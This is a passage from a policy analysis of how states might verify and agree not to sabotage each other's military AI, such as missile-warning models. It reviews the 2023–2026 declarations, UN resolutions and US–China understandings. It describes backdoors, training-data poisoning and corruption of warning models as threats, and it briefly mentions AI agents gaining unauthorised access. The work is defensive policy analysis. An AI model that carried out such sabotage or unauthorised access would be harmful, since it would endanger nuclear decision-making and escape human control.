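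4. **Run the tests in a sealed computer.** A loads the model, and the computer confirms that it matches the hash. Engineers from both countries have read and approved the test program. The computer has no outside connection, displays only the agreed answers, and both sides watch A erase it afterwards.
5. **Compare the records.** Another sealed computer looks for A's suspicious addresses and times in B's logs. It reports only the matches, so A does not see B's other operations and B does not see the rest of A's evidence.
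6. **Sign a report.** Inspectors and escorts both signed each measurement under the INF Treaty, and they recorded any ambiguity that they could not resolve. The report on A's model would likewise give separate findings on whether anyone interfered, who did it and whether a government was responsible.

Short answers limit how much information leaks. Twenty yes-or-no answers can convey at most 20 bits, while the model's weights may fill billions. But even one answer can be damaging if it reveals a weakness B might not have known about, such as a tendency to overlook launches beside fires. A should therefore take the model out of service before the test begins.

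A could also cheat by planting a backdoor in its own model and blaming B. Sending a hash after the incident would not expose this. If each country deposited a hash of every protected model with a neutral party on the day the model entered service, A could not pass off a model it had doctored later as the one it had installed. This would still not expose a backdoor that A had put in the training data from the start.

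Sealed computers are currently the weakest part of the procedure. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand a well-resourced government trying to extract their secrets. For a small warning model, the two countries could instead use simple, older computers that both sides can examine thoroughly, but a large language model would not run on them.

The greatest difficulty is a suspect that refuses to take part or hands over incomplete records. B would have good reason to do either if it had attacked, but it might also be protecting an operation against a third country. Iraq's behaviour in the 1990s shows why refusal should not be treated as a confession. A could ask B to answer only the question about the ten addresses, which would expose very little, and refusing even that would be more suspicious. The procedure would probably take weeks, so A's leaders would still have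 to rely on a hotline, a second sensor and their own patience in the first hours.

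## What governments have agreed so far

Governments have not yet promised to refrain from attacking each other's military AI, which is the promise a joint inquiry would check. Since 2023 they have issued declarations, resolutions and summit statements on military AI. Nearly all of these concern how a state handles its own systems, and none of the public texts limits what a state may do to another state's systems.

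### An American declaration and three summits

In February 2023 the United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and in November it launched a revised version with several dozen other governments. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is not legally binding. Endorsing states pledge to review whether their systems are lawful, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, test systems throughout their working lives, and be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. These pledges do not rule out attacks on a rival's military AI, such as poisoning its training data.

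The revised version left out the February draft's call for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already accepted that wording in 2022. The omission matters because "informing" extends the commitment beyond the leader's decision to the warnings and analysis that precede it, where interference would do the most harm.

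The formula appeared again in September 2024, in the "Blueprint for Action" from the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul. The Dutch government had started the summit series in The Hague.

| Summit | Governments that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
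| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only 35 of the 80 states present signed the A Coruña text, short of a majority. France, Germany, Britain and Ukraine signed, according to Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*, a Norwegian summary of a Reuters report. Officials described a dilemma in which a country that limits itself may fall behind rivals that do not. Strained relations between Washington and its European allies also made governments hesitate.

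More states may sign later. But if governments hesitate over non-binding principles for their own systems, a promise to give up a military option is unlikely to start at REAIM.

### Votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved its first resolution on military AI in 2024. The vote was 165 to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia and North Korea voted against it. The resolution listed miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks of military AI, and encouraged states to address them.

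The UN General Assembly appears to have last voted on military AI and on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) on 1 December 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports that the successor to the 2024 resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution but voted against its successor, as did Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. China neither opposed the new resolution nor abstained.

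The main practical result was a meeting on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. It brought together states and non-governmental organisations and was the first such gathering under UN auspices, according to Klare (2026) in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, was to send the First Committee a factual summary. The talks built on the secretary-general's first report on military AI. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin count that report among the signs that governments were giving the subject more attention in 2025.

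The resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) was new in 2025 and comes closer to the proposed promise. Mexico proposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, and the Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded human "control and oversight" over NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The resolution thus allows for AI in these systems, and it covers the whole network as well as the final decision.

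The resolution is about how nuclear-armed states run their own networks. A lawyer could argue that it also rules out interference with another state's networks, since a human cannot control a warning network that an enemy has corrupted, but that would stretch the text. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are also not binding.

The bigger difficulty is that six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Britain, France and the United States had themselves promised human control in 2022, so they were probably objecting to the wording, or to other states making demands about their nuclear networks, more than to the principle. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step towards reducing risk, and the divide between nuclear and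 non-nuclear states as one of its limits.

The same divide was visible a year later, in December 2026, when 75 states at a review conference for the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control of those weapons and warned about AI in nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat. India had told the First Committee in October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" (News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026)). India's principle does not specify how much AI may shape the information those humans receive.

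### Autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for longer, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. On 21 November 2026 the members agreed to work on a possible accord over the next two years, but did not commit to making it binding. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had backed regulating weapons with little or no human oversight. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such regulation.

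The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Russian objections over procedure also forced several meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Even a successful accord would probably do little to prevent attacks on military AI, because the negotiators are discussing weapons that choose their own targets. That category leaves out systems that are not weapons, such as the Maven Smart System or a model that reads missile-warning data.

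### What Biden and Xi agreed

The most relevant agreement between the United States and China began with difficult talks. American officials went to Geneva in May 2024 hoping to discuss AI that escapes human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation treated those concerns as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

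Six months later, in Peru, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is much narrower than an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it. China could still let software combine its satellite and radar data, estimate the chance of an attack and rank possible responses, as long as a person then decides. The United States could corrupt that software without breaching the statement.

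The statement's advantage is that the leaders of both countries accepted it. But it came without definitions, a complaints procedure or a date for the next discussion. According to Sullivan, the Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. That changed in the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

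### A dialogue and an incident channel

China and the United States held the first round of the new dialogue in September 2026, as part of their economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Donald Trump and Xi then endorsed further talks when they met in Washington late that month.

The Chinese and American governments each published their own account of the summit. China's, which Lonergan quotes, mentions continued dialogue, joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI and the principle that "AI must be kept under human control". The American account is more specific about procedure and mentions another exchange due by November and a channel for reporting incidents.

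China calls its talks with the United States an AI dialogue, while the White House uses "super intelligence" (SI) and said the leaders had chosen that term, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Taken literally, the American term would exclude a small image classifier in a missile-warning network from the arrangement.

The two governments have not said publicly who will staff the incident channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after a report. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers for a report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would start with serious physical or economic harm, such as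 an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report incidents.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides the possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. She says news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Neither category covers a human hacker who corrupts a military model without using AI. The two governments could close this gap by adding suspected interference with an AI system to the list of reportable incidents. A worried government could then use the channel to ask about an AI incident before acting, as the 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow allowed for missile warning.

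On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the United States, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list this exchange or model testing among the topics.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. UDN had given the date as 27 November, but EconoTimes wrote on 17 November that the governments had announced no date.

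### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and described the agreement in different ways. He said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He added that no major operation should be launched "without a human being involved", The Straits Times reported.

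Under the first version, a person would have to be involved whenever a ship's defences fired at an incoming missile, while the other two might require only that somebody approve the campaign in which the ship was fighting. Bessent did not say what makes an action "major" or how much involvement is enough.

China's account is vaguer still. The official news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Xinhua's wording does not mention military decisions. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but the White House had not answered a request for more detail when Frudd (2026) described the agreement in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. No written statement from the talks included the understanding.

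The two leaders probably did discuss human control, since both sides mention it. It is less clear what they agreed, and the only guidance for a general who wanted to follow the understanding is a television interview. Even the broadest version of the understanding limits only how each country uses its own AI, so either could still order hackers to corrupt the other's systems.

In Shenzhen, the two sides also agreed to draft an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Its account does not mention AI in connection with the plan.

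### Confidence-building without enforcement

On 6 November, between the two summits, Erica Lonergan published the analysis described earlier. Lonergan suggests that confidence-building measures like the September arrangements, even without verification or enforcement, could make the two countries less opaque to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation.

Lonergan explains why they might want this much and no more. AI is central to their rivalry, and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to seize "the commanding heights" of science and technology. Yet both governments worry about AI's influence on nuclear decisions, and China also sees AI as a threat to the Communist Party's security at home. Talking requires little of either side and leaves both free to compete.

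The Shenzhen understanding fits this analysis less neatly because, like arms control, it is supposed to limit what armed forces do. But it has no agreed text and no way to detect a breach, so in practice it also serves to signal intentions. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

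The incident channel is still worth taking seriously under Lonergan's classification, because it could become a place for states to take complaints. The older promises described earlier held up best when both sides had such a place and depended on what the promise protected. Officials have yet to show that they will use the channel when relations are bad.

### What the main powers want

The United States wants to keep its lead in AI and its freedom to act. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, its representative firmly opposed global governance of AI and "shifting responsibility" to international organisations, according to the Russian technology site CNews. Trump has said he is open to "reasonable" rules, but not to any that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Frudd reports that on 30 September, days after the Washington summit, his secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced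 an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The administration seems willing to make limited arrangements with Beijing that leave Washington in control, but not to accept rules written at the UN.

China argues for rules in principle. At the same Security Council meeting, it called for limits and close cooperation, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "some major powers" of using AI to preserve their technological superiority. In its 2021 position paper on military AI, which Lonergan quotes, China warned of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and the escalation of conflicts, the dangers that a restraint commitment is meant to reduce. But China declined to endorse the texts from Seoul and A Coruña, and its own proposals tend to be too general to rule out much.

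Russia has resisted most attempts to discuss military AI at the UN. It voted against both Assembly resolutions in 2025 and has long argued that existing law is adequate for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 it won a committee vote on its own AI resolution by 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December. The resolution opposes monopolies on AI and expressly excludes military uses, as CNews reported.

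Many states want binding rules, but they have little influence over the main military powers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows roughly how many governments support action on the subject. These states mainly want human control over weapons and nuclear decisions. They have not prioritized restricting interference with other countries' AI, perhaps because few of them have military AI to protect or hackers to restrain.

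### Where a restraint clause could go

Negotiators who wanted to add a promise of restraint to something that already exists would have several options, all of them imperfect.

| Possible home | Do both the United States and China take part? | How close is its subject? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No, only the United States | A state's care of its own systems | Neither China nor Russia has joined |
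| UN resolution on AI in NC3, 2025 | Both could vote, but the United States opposed it | Very close | Six nuclear-armed states voted against it |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | Yes | Weapons only | Any member can block a text |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Yes | Close, but only the final decision | No procedure for following it up |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Yes | Accidents and possibly attacks | No public rules |
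| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Yes | Each country's own use of AI | No agreed text |

The 2024 statement is the best basis for a promise of mutual restraint. Both countries have accepted its principle, and it concerns the systems for which restraint matters most. The promise also follows fairly naturally from that principle, because a leader who receives false information from his warning system does not fully control the decision to use nuclear weapons. One more sentence could make the promise explicit, for example: "Neither country will corrupt, falsify or disable the information on which the other relies to decide whether to use nuclear weapons."

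This wording deliberately leaves out AI, so an attacker would not have to know which computers run AI. It also covers false information, which the 1989 agreement on command networks did not clearly cover. The planned document on strategic stability would be a natural place to publish the wording, and states could use the incident channel to ask about suspected breaches. Colin Kahl's proposed pledge would also build on the 2024 statement, but it would forbid only interference that uses AI.

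The United States and China would each have to give up any plan to stop the other's missiles by deceiving or disabling the systems behind them. Both would probably refuse to list every protected network, because the list would help an attacker if the promise failed. Chinese officials might also suspect that the proposal was another American trap. Trump would have to build on a statement by Biden, although the human control that Bessent announced in Shenzhen goes further than Biden's statement.

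The dialogue's link to trade is another problem. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. A dispute over such measures could interrupt the AI talks just when the two governments needed them. Finance and trade officials also run the talks, and they do not command the hackers whom the new sentence would have to restrain.
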